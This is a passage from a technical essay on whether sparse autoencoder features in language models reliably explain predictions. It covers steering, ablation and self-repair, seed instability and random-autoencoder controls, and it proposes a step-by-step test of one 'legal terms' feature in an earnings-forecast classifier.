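They tested 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both.

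One feature at layer 8, which is active on forms of the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on the topic of the model's text. Strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if each preceding word were "primary". By contrast, steering with a feature for hair at layer 22, which has an output score of 0.81, produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

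Choosing features by output score made steering much more effective. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a score of at least 0.9, the average number of favoured tokens in a generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. On a separate benchmark, the steering score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546, though asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering towards it.

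The earnings-call study used layers 12 and 20 of these two models, and the study of economic forecasts used layer 20. Both layers are close to the middle, where features seldom promote the words on their own lists. Such features could still affect a forecast. A feature that detects layoffs could make a forecast gloomier without making the model write "layoffs", just as the feature for "primary" led to "school".

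In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tried to identify each feature's role from the model's weights, without running any text. They compared the feature's decoder direction with the output vocabulary and checked whether the ten highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group, such as "trust", "distrust" and "trusted". On average, 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed this test. These shares depend on cut-offs that they chose so that half the features at one layer would pass each criterion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was almost zero in the early layers and over 50% in the last one.

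They then deleted 100 of the passing features per layer, each on the text that activated it most. The logit of the token the feature most promotes changed by a median of between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For matched features without a coherent group of tokens, the median change was between 0.02 and 0.13. A logit change of 0.8 changes a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2, so these are real effects, at least on the texts where they should be largest. But they are effects on the promoted token itself, and a feature that promotes "warranty" may not affect whether the model predicts "increase" or "decrease".

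Some of the remaining features may affect attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. Liu and Deng identified features whose directions strongly influence attention in the next layer. Some of these shape a token's query, which helps determine how much attention each earlier token gets. Deleting one changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as deleting a matched feature. For example, a feature labelled "exceptions in legal text" could be active on the word "except" and determine which clause of a contract the model uses next. Deleting it could change the answer even if the list of output tokens it promotes looks meaningless.

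If interpretable features were generally the influential ones, a good label would be weak evidence of influence. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 autoencoders for three language models. They gave each autoencoder an interpretability score, based on how well a judge could use its labels to predict activations, and a steering score. The steering score combined how well the steered model's text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English.

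Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.298 between the autoencoders' interpretability and their steering performance. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. The size of this improvement had no clear relation to interpretability (tau = −0.069).

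Wang and colleagues overreach when they take the second result as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering features. They compared interpretability with the percentage improvement in steering score, not with the final score, and an autoencoder that started with a low score had more room to improve. Both results also come from comparing whole autoencoders, so they can't show whether the features with the clearest labels have the most influence within a single autoencoder.

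### How a real cause can survive deletion

Deleting a feature may leave an answer unchanged because other parts of the model carry the same information. Imagine a model that considers a loan application with two related problems, each with its own feature:

| Features deleted | Log-odds of rejection |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| "Missed payments" | 1.9 |
| "Debt collection" | 1.9 |
| Both | 0.3 |

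Deleting any one of the features seems to have an effect of only 0.1, but deleting them all together has an effect of 1.7. A researcher who deleted them only one at a time would conclude that the applicant's credit history hardly mattered, when it was the main reason for the rejection.

In real models, other components can compensate for deleted ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from GPT-2, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, which move information between tokens, help write the name. The logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 2.57, and deleting all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Deleting both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

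*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is deleted, another compensates by having a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in several models, though it was noisy and incomplete. All this evidence comes from attention heads and layers, and *The Hydra Effect* left open whether the same happens with features. An autoencoder may also create redundancy by splitting one concept among several features.

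Researchers disagree about how the compensation works. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become important only after the deletion. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no such backups are needed. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. Many later units already counteracted these neurons in the unmodified model. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the margin for the right answer and a later unit responds by subtracting 1. Deleting the neuron removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 2 rather than 3, which can be mistaken for something repairing a third of the damage.

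They tested this by weakening the neurons' signal in steps. A unit that switches on should not respond until some threshold, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. Of 81 later units, 68 responded in a clear straight line, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had selected the units because they promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ in other units.

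Which account is right affects how hard the compensation is to find. A counterweight has a measurable effect before any deletion, but a dormant backup may look exactly like an irrelevant unit. Testing every pair would find backups of this kind, but 16,384 features make about 134 million pairs. Gong and colleagues instead delete the known units first and then measure how much the effect of every other unit grows:

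$$\text{growth}_u = (\text{effect of deleting } u \text{ after the first deletion}) - (\text{effect of deleting } u \text{ alone})$$

This procedure takes only about two runs per unit. In the GPT-2 example, it distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the undisturbed model. A researcher could apply the same procedure to features before concluding that a legal concept did not influence an answer.

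### How amplification can create an effect

Amplifying a feature too strongly can make it appear to drive predictions when it normally doesn't. Suppose a feature never activates above 8 on real earnings calls, and the later layers respond to its direction only above 20. Amplifying it to 40 could turn a forecast from "increase" to "decrease", although the feature has never influenced a forecast on a real call.

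Steering that is too strong is sometimes easy to notice. In the experiments by Arad and colleagues, steering too strongly with the hair feature made the model repeat "hair" until the text ended. The same breakdown wouldn't be visible on a question with two possible answers, because a model that has stopped making sense still has to favour one of them. The output score also relies on very strong steering, at ten times the strongest activation of any feature at that point, so the hair feature's score of 0.81 doesn't describe its normal effect.

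Ahmad and colleagues put deletion and amplification on one scale, which helps to judge whether a dose is realistic. They start from two texts that differ only in the fact of interest. If a unit's activation is $a$ on the original text and $a'$ on the altered one, the dose for setting it to $v$ is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The original text has a dose of 1 and the altered text a dose of −1. Between these values, the measured responses were nearly linear. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off and some units' effects reversed. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally lowered the margin for the right answer by 2.1, but raised it by 3.9 at the strongest dose. Measuring the neuron only at that dose would therefore suggest the opposite of its normal effect.

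Setting a feature to zero can also be an extreme change. Suppose a feature for debt has an activation of 6 on an article about a struggling company and 4 on the same article rewritten to make the company healthy. The midpoint is 5, so setting the feature to zero gives $\lambda = 2(5-0)/(4-6) = -5$, far outside the range between the two articles. This matters less for features that are inactive on most texts, because zero is their usual value. But a feature for monetary values may be active throughout every earnings call, and the model may never have processed a call without that feature active.

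A gentler test sets the feature to 4, its value on the rewritten article, and leaves everything else as it was for the original. If the forecast improves, changing that feature affects the forecast at a strength that occurs in real text. This is also better evidence about the label than an ordinary deletion, because the two articles differ only in the company's debts. The researchers who steered Gemma towards caution chose steering strengths to reach target probabilities, so they would still have to compare those strengths with the feature's activations on real financial texts.

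## Whether the finding survives a different or a random autoencoder

A deletion experiment tests a feature from one autoencoder. Another autoencoder trained on the same language model may lack that feature, or may have a similar one whose deletion has a different effect. If a study concludes that a model's forecasts depend on "legal terms", that conclusion should hold regardless of which autoencoder the researchers used.

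Many dictionaries can rebuild the same model's activity about equally well. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) lists several choices that affect which one training produces. One is the dictionary's size, since larger dictionaries tend to have more specific features. Others are the rule that keeps most features inactive and training settings such as the learning rate. Even with all of these fixed, the result depends on the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights.

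### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two Top-K autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The researchers then paired features across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

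A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, allowing an angle of about 45 degrees, yet only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight.

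A feature can get a good label without recurring. These are four of the pairs that Paulo and Belrose published, with the detection score of each label in brackets:

| Feature in the first autoencoder | Its partner in the second | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Country abbreviations in Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) | 0.10 |
| Articles and other common words in formal and legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words between clauses (0.46) | 0.27 |
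| Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) | 0.44 |
| Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) | 0.75 |

The three features without a real partner all have legal labels. A legal label can therefore score 0.91 even though the feature it describes doesn't reappear in the next training run. This doesn't show that legal features are especially unstable, because the researchers chose pairs with a high score on one side and a low score on the other.

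Earlier results were more favourable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose mention that more than 90% of features recurred in work on GPT-2. Those dictionaries were smaller and used a penalty on activation instead of the Top-K rule. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the penalty and less with larger dictionaries.

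According to Google's interpretability team, every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the collection behind Neuronpedia's Gemma-2 features, started from the same seed. The labels in the earnings-call study come from this collection, so we can't use it to test how much they depend on the seed. Comparing neighbouring layers doesn't solve this, because the shared seed may make their features look more alike.

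### The features that recur matter more

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and calculated for each feature $i$ in one of them

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other autoencoders with a feature at cosine} \geq 0.7}{95}$$

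The average was about 0.75. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

The researchers compared removing random sets of stable features with removing sets of unstable ones four times as large, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. The labels also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

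This is a good defence of SAEs in general, but it averages over many features and ordinary text. A rare feature for warranty exclusions could be unstable, contribute almost nothing to GPT-2's overall performance and still matter for a question about a warranty.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs collectively cover much the same directions. Each autoencoder seems to divide a common region of the model's activity differently. A feature that doesn't reappear may therefore describe something real in the model, but its boundaries come partly from the autoencoder.

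### The simplest case: features for a single word

A feature may reappear in another autoencoder but have a different effect there. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". The correct label for each of these features is the word itself, so researchers can match features across autoencoders by word, without having to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

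The study covers 3.9 million features from six language models. For the deletion experiments, the researchers selected features whose decoder directions pointed clearly towards one word in the model's vocabulary. They deleted each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and measured how much that word's logit changed.

They deleted other features of similar strength as matched controls, and ran this test at every layer for seven combinations of model and autoencoder. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, deleting the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did.

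They also checked whether the word kept its place in the ranking of possible words, which they read directly from the activity at the layer where they had deleted the feature. They counted the word as recovered if its rank stayed within about twice its old value, since other features evidently still carried it.

| Language model | Autoencoders | Layers with a significant drop | Words recovered | Median change in logit |
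|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% | −0.0024 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% | −0.0050 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% | −0.0055 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% | −0.0030 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% | −0.0270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% | −0.0031 |

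With Llama Scope, the word recovered 96% to 98% of the time. With the other autoencoders, it recovered 62% to 71% of the time, except for one combination at 91%. Cho and colleagues conclude that the same word can depend on one feature in one family of autoencoders, while in another family other features can back it up.

The table supports this less clearly than it seems to. They tested Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a model derived from it, and the other families only on Gemma models, so the difference may come from the language models. The measures also conflict. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recovery rate but by far the largest median fall in the logit, enough to cut the word's odds by about 31%. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the median fall cuts the odds by only 0.2%. A word's score can fall considerably while the word stays near the top of the ranking, so a high recovery rate doesn't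 mean the deletion had no effect on the output.

A comparison within the same Gemma models is better evidence. The researchers found 627 cases where a Gemma Scope feature and a BatchTopK feature at the same layer represented the same word. Recovery was nearly the same, at 65.6% and 67.5%. But deleting the BatchTopK features disturbed later layers more and lowered the word's rank by an average of 278 places, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the word's logit by 0.38 with one autoencoder, which divides its odds by about 1.5, and by 2.72 with the other, which divides them by about 15.

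The two autoencoders agreed in 93% of cases on how many later layers a deletion disturbed when the words were code or mathematics, but in only 29% when they were function words such as "the".

Training settings alone can produce such differences. In Top-K autoencoders for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average fall in the logit was 0.152 when 25 features could be active at once and 0.036 when 100 could. The language model and dictionary size were the same, so this one setting caused the fourfold difference in a feature's apparent importance.

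Applying this to a feature such as "legal terms" is an extrapolation. Cho and colleagues argue that if effects differ even for single words, those of more complex features plausibly differ at least as much, and they call this "a scope argument rather than a demonstrated bound". The argument seems reasonable, since researchers comparing two "legal terms" features would also have to establish that both represent the same thing. But the results for code suggest that specialised vocabulary may be more consistent than common words, and legal vocabulary could resemble either. Researchers would have to delete legal features in several autoencoders to settle the question.

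### Autoencoders with random parts

Comparing trained autoencoders with each other doesn't show how much training contributes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three kinds of partly random autoencoder got labels almost as good as those of trained ones. The paper also tested them on probing and on editing facts. The first kind kept its decoder directions at random values and learned only when to activate each feature. The second kept its encoder weights random, so training adjusted only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the third, training could move each decoder direction only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

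In the probing test, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story, from one feature or from five. In the editing test, the researchers exchanged features between texts to change one fact and leave others alone, for example to move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. These are the scores for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

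| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than the random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The researchers describe the random versions as matching the trained one, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different random autoencoders, and neither does well on both tests.

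The version that did best at editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $\mathbf{r}$ can have the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Training can choose $\mathbf{v}$, so the feature may have a cosine of 0.6 with something meaningful in the model. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

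The random encoder's result is the more worrying one for studies that fit a classifier to features. Its features are little more than random weighted sums of the activity, yet the best one still identifies a concept 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

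### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model's weights instead and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model labelled 100 features per autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels with fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In a control that replaced every token with fresh random noise, the scores were close to chance.

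A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still processes the same word in a similar way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find easily labeled features for single words. One such feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its label was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". If that label appeared in a table of features from a legal study, a reader could mistake the feature for one about ownership.

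Features in trained models can also have labels broader than their strongest examples support. A feature at layer 8 of the trained Pythia-6.9B is labeled as being about "economic concepts, development, and business", but its three strongest examples all activate on the word "Development" in names such as "Economic Development Corporation". The feature may respond more broadly when it activates more weakly, but those examples don't show this.

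Heap and colleagues also found a difference in favour of SAEs. They used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different words, as the study of economic forecasts did for topics. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many words and still had accurate labels. In random models it stayed low, and features that responded to many words tended to have poor labels. An applied study could calculate the entropy of every feature it reports. A "contracts" feature that responds only to "agreement" would have an entropy near zero, even if its label scored well.

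### The same predictions with different explanations

A classifier's accuracy can stay the same when its explanation changes. Suppose one autoencoder has a contracts feature and a regulation feature, with sums $a_1$ and $a_2$ on each earnings call. A second autoencoder divides the same information differently, so that $b_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $b_2 = a_1 - a_2$. (Activations can't be negative, so this requires $a_1$ to be at least as large as $a_2$ on every call.) Then

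$$0.6\,a_1 + 0.2\,a_2 = 0.4\,b_1 + 0.2\,b_2$$

The two regressions make identical predictions, so they have the same AUC. A study using the first autoencoder would report that contracts have three times the weight of regulation. With the second, it would report that the most important feature responds to both contracts and regulation, and might label it "formal business language".

The two classifiers in SAE-FiRE may be a real example. Their AUCs were nearly equal, but their published top features had no label in common. The classifiers used different language models, so their features were bound to differ. But if the AUC were evidence for the labels, it would support both sets of labels about equally. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

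### Checks that an applied study can afford

The check that takes the least computation is to refit the classifier on resampled data. For earnings calls, resampling whole companies is better than resampling individual calls, because calls by the same company resemble each other. After 100 refits, the researchers can report how often each feature was among the top five and whether its weight kept the same sign. The trade-secret study used this kind of resampling. Resampling tests whether the choice of features is stable within one dictionary, so the dictionary itself needs a separate check.

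A researcher could check the finding with a second autoencoder, which often already exists. Cho and colleagues compared several published autoencoders with 16,384 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same layer and dictionary size as in the smaller earnings-call classifier. The researcher could run the same calls through one of these and look for a feature that is active on the same tokens and has a similar decoder direction. If that feature also ranks highly with the same sign, the explanation doesn't depend on the first dictionary. To test a claim about the model's own answer, the researcher would repeat the deletion and its matched controls with the second feature.

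Training even one or two more autoencoders with new seeds would be informative, because most features in the GPT-2 study were either very stable or very unstable. If two more were trained, a feature with a 95% chance of reappearing in each would appear in both about 90% of the time, while a feature with a 5% chance would appear in both only 0.25% of the time.

If no feature in the second autoencoder matches the original, the finding may still hold for a group of features. The second autoencoder may have split "legal terms" into several features, and deleting them together might have the same effect as deleting the original one. If so, researchers could report that the forecast depends on something legal in the text, but they shouldn't report a weight for any single feature.

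Researchers can also combine several autoencoders from the start. Gadgil and colleagues average the reconstructions of autoencoders trained with different seeds, which amounts to joining their dictionaries. They report that the combination is more stable and detects concepts better than a single autoencoder of the same total size. But the joined dictionary contains near-copies of many features, so a regression may spread one concept's weight across its copies.

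A random autoencoder tests whether the trained features were needed. For a classifier, the simplest version requires no training. Its encoder weights are random, and its thresholds are set so that its features are active about as often as the trained ones. If 1,500 of these random features also gave an AUC of about 0.66 on earnings surprises, the learned dictionary would not be the reason for the accuracy. The partly random versions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours each to train on one graphics processor, which most research groups could manage.

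The researchers should also label the random autoencoder's best features, using the same method. If readers can't tell the two lists of labels apart, the labels mostly reflect the subject of the texts.

A proxy can pass all of these checks. For example, a feature that predicts earnings only because it tracks call length would probably have a match in the second dictionary, with the same sign and a similar label.

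## A full test of one contract-and-warranty feature

The first feature in SAE-FiRE's list for Gemma-2-2B is feature 4334, labeled "legal terms and phrases related to contracts and warranties". Zhang and colleagues used it with 1,499 other features to predict earnings surprises. To call it a decision factor, a researcher would have to show that contract and warranty content changes a forecast through this feature.

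### The feature's page

Neuronpedia gives the feature a density of 0.762%, which would make it active on about 76 tokens of a 10,000-token call. The tokens that its direction promotes most are mainly fragments of computer code, such as "AddHtmlAttribute", "RegistryLite" and "MessageBoxIcon", and none is a legal term. This is only weak evidence against the label, because similar fragments appear among the top tokens for other legal features.

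Other features with warranty labels have more informative lists. One that Neuronpedia labels "legal terminologies and disclaimers related to warranties" favours "liability" and its German equivalent, "Haftung". Another, labelled "terms related to warranty and liability in a legal context", favours "boat", "outboard" and "Yamaha", so its effect on the output may have more to do with boats than with warranties.

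The label for feature 4334 comes from general text, so the researcher should first read earnings-call passages that activate it at every strength, from weak to strong. These passages might concern product guarantees, supply agreements or the legal notice at the start of the call. The researcher then writes an exact description of the feature and uses it unchanged for the rest of the test.

### Which prediction the claim is about

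The claim may concern the regression's prediction or Gemma's own answer to a question such as "Will next quarter's profit beat the forecasts?" The two need different experiments:

| | The regression's prediction | Gemma's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to explain | Log-odds of a positive surprise | Log-odds of "yes" against "no" |
| How to delete the feature | Replace its sum with the average and recalculate | Subtract its direction wherever it is active and run Gemma again |
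| How to look for substitutes | Refit the regression without it | Delete related features along with it |
| Role of the decoder direction | None | Later layers receive it |

If Gemma gives almost the same log-odds after every call, there is no variation to explain and the test can stop. The researcher should also ask the question in several wordings, since an effect that appears with only one wording may come from the prompt.

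### Thresholds fixed in advance

In a regression on 1,500 features, a single feature is unlikely to matter much. If the log-odds are well calibrated and roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 0.657 implies that they vary between calls with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If all the contributions were independent and equally large, each would have a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{1500}} \approx 0.015$$

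That would typically change an 80% probability by only a quarter of a percentage point. A reasonable minimum effect for naming a feature as a reason is 0.1, which changes the same probability by about 1.6 points.

The other thresholds below are also judgements. Another researcher could choose different ones, but only before seeing the results. A result that falls between the thresholds in the two columns is inconclusive.

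| Step | Supports the claim | Counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out passages with and without legal content | Sorts at least 75% correctly | Sorts under 65% correctly |
| 2. Rewritten passages | Follows the legal fact in at least 75 of 100 pairs | Follows it in fewer than 50 |
| 3. Standard disclaimers left out | At least half of the association or effect remains | The 95% interval lies below half |
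| 4. Calls of similar length, industry and year | At least half remains | The 95% interval lies below half |
| 5. Deletion | Typical change of at least 0.1 in the log-odds | Under 0.05, even with related features deleted |
| 6. Matched and random features | Larger effect than at least 95 of 100 controls | Larger than fewer than 80 |
| 7. A second autoencoder | A matching feature or group has the same sign and at least half the effect | No match, or the opposite sign |
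| 8. Later years | Same sign and at least half the association or effect | The 95% interval lies below half |

### Legal content or legal words

In step 1, readers who can't see the activations choose 200 passages about contracts or warranties and 200 of similar length about other business matters, such as hiring. All 400 come from calls that weren't used to select the feature. The researcher sets an activation cut-off using different passages, then counts how many of the 400 the cut-off sorts correctly.

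A 75% threshold is realistic for this dictionary. According to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, the best single feature averages 76% accuracy on a standard set of classification tasks, and the best five average 88%. The page also lists a context size of 1,024 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues processed up to 20,000 tokens of each call. The feature may behave differently late in a call, so half of the passages should come from there.

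Step 2 uses pairs in which the legal fact and the legal words are in different passages. "We now repair any pump that fails within five years, free of charge" describes a warranty without using the word. "Margins contract every winter, but nothing warrants a change of plan" contains legal-looking words but no legal fact. A feature for legal content should be more active on the first sentence, while a word detector should be more active on the second. On 100 such pairs, a pure word detector would score close to zero.

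The researcher should also compare the pump sentence with "Our warranty covers every pump for five years". If activation falls by more than half without the word "warranty", the feature depends partly on wording, even if it passes the test with pairs.

Another legal feature shows why this step is necessary. Neuronpedia labels it "legal terminology and references to allegations or contentions in a legal context". Its strongest examples include "contention", "allegation" and "claimed", and the tokens it promotes are forms of "claim". It might also activate when an insurer's executives discuss claims paid after a storm.

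### Disclaimers and long calls

The legal warning at the start of a call can help the regression tell calls apart if its length varies. Some companies read out a long warning, while others refer listeners to a website. In step 3, the researcher divides the feature's sum into two parts,

$$s = s_{\text{disclaimer}} + s_{\text{rest}}$$

and estimates a separate weight for each. If only $s_{\text{disclaimer}}$ has a clear association with surprises, the feature is a proxy for boilerplate. Gemma should still process the whole transcript, because deleting the warning could change the activations in the rest of the call. To test Gemma's own answer, the researcher would instead replace the warning with neutral text of the same length and check whether deleting the feature still has an effect.

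The researcher can separate the effect of a call's length in a similar way. Let $n$ be the number of tokens in a call and $\bar{r}$ the feature's average activation per token across all the calls. The feature's contribution then splits exactly:

$$\beta(s-\bar{s}) = \beta(s-n\bar{r}) + \beta(n\bar{r}-\bar{s})$$

The term with $s-n\bar{r}$ measures whether the call has more contract language than usual for its length. The term with $n\bar{r}-\bar{s}$ depends only on length.

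Some features with legal labels may measure little more than the number of tokens in a text. Neuronpedia labels feature 6810 of the same autoencoder "terms related to software licensing and legal disclaimers", but it is active on 44.6% of tokens.

Step 4 compares calls of similar length from the same industry and year. With five bands of length, ten industries and three years, the 9,324 calls in SAE-FiRE's sample would fall into 150 groups. Each group would average about 62 calls, with perhaps 12 negative surprises. That's too few to draw a conclusion from any one group, so the researcher has to combine the differences across groups. The comparison should also account for the previous quarter's surprise.

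### Deletion and its controls

For the regression in step 5, replacing the feature's sum with its average subtracts exactly $\beta(s-\bar{s})$ from the log-odds of each call. The researcher then refits the regression without the feature. If refitting hardly changes the predictions, feature 4334 isn't necessary for the forecast, though the original regression may still have used it.

To test how deleting the feature changes Gemma's own answer, the researcher should keep the reconstruction error, which is the part of Gemma's activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. According to Neuronpedia, replacing Gemma's activity with this autoencoder's reconstruction raises the model's loss from 2.94 to 3.05. That increase lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 10%, which could hide the effect of a single feature.

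Deleting only this feature may also miss an effect it shares with other features. Neuronpedia lists another feature in the same autoencoder under "legal terminology and references related to contracts and agreements", with a density of 0.962%. The researcher should delete the two features separately and then together.

Step 6 repeats the deletion with 100 non-legal features that are active about as often and as strongly as 4334 on earnings calls. For the regression, these have to come from the other 1,499 features, because the rest of the dictionary has no weight in it. Another 100 features, with random encoder weights adjusted so that they are active as often as 4334, can each replace it in a refitted regression. If many of them contribute as much as 4334, the learned feature isn't unusually useful for the prediction.

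A threshold of 95 out of 100 still lets through about one unimportant feature in 20. If a researcher tested ten unrelated features this way and none of them mattered, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

### Another autoencoder and later calls

Matching features by label in step 7 could lead to the wrong conclusion. In a second autoencoder for the same layer, with 32,768 features, feature 469 has the closest label, "legal terminology and concepts related to contracts and warranties". But its density on Neuronpedia is 7.115%, more than nine times that of feature 4334. The tokens it most suppresses are full stops, colons and semicolons, so it may have more to do with punctuation than with law.

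A better candidate is labelled "legal terms and concepts related to contractual obligations and warranty provisions" and has a density of 0.182%, according to Neuronpedia. It shares a few top tokens with 4334, including "RegistryLite" and "AnchorStyles", but those fragments are too common to show that the features match. The researcher should compare the two features' activations and decoder directions and, if no single feature matches, look for a group of features that does.

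Step 8 applies the original weights to later calls, without refitting. It needs a larger sample than SAE-FiRE's test set. If a fifth of the surprises are negative, the standard error of an association measured per standard deviation of the feature is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.16\,N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of calls. For 1,389 calls this is 0.067, so a true association of 0.1 would often look like chance. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4,900 calls, and more if the researcher controls for length and industry.

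Google released Gemma 2 in 2024, so its training text may include news about the 2014 results it is asked to forecast. A fair test of forecasting would use calls made after its training data ends.

### What each pattern of results supports

No single step settles the question, but the combination of results is informative:

| Explanation | Rewritten passages | Disclaimers out, similar calls compared | Deletion | Second autoencoder |
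|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real factor | Follows the legal fact | Association or effect remains | Larger effect than controls | A match has a similar effect |
| Word detector | Follows the words | May remain | May have a large effect | Often has a match |
| Proxy for boilerplate or length | Either | Association mostly disappears | May have a large effect | Often has a match |
| Redundant carrier | Follows the legal fact | Association or effect remains | Refitting restores the predictions, or Gemma's answer changes much more when related features go too | One feature or a group may have the effect |
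| Product of the autoencoder | Either | Either | Has an effect in the first autoencoder | No feature or group has a similar effect |

More than one explanation can be right. For example, a feature that detects the word "warranty" may also be a proxy for long disclaimers.

### An invented proxy for length

Suppose a researcher tests the claim about the regression on 9,000 calls, with these invented results:

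| Step | Invented result |
|---|---|
| 1. Held-out passages | 81% sorted correctly |
| 2. Rewritten passages | Follows the legal fact in 84 of 100 pairs |
| 3. Disclaimers left out | 90% of the association remains |
| 4. Similar calls | Association falls from 0.16 to 0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.07) |
| 5. Deletion | Typical change of 0.16 in the log-odds |
| 6. Controls | Larger effect than 97 of 100 |
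| 7. Second autoencoder | Match has 80% of the effect |
| 8. Later years | Uncontrolled association is still 0.15 |

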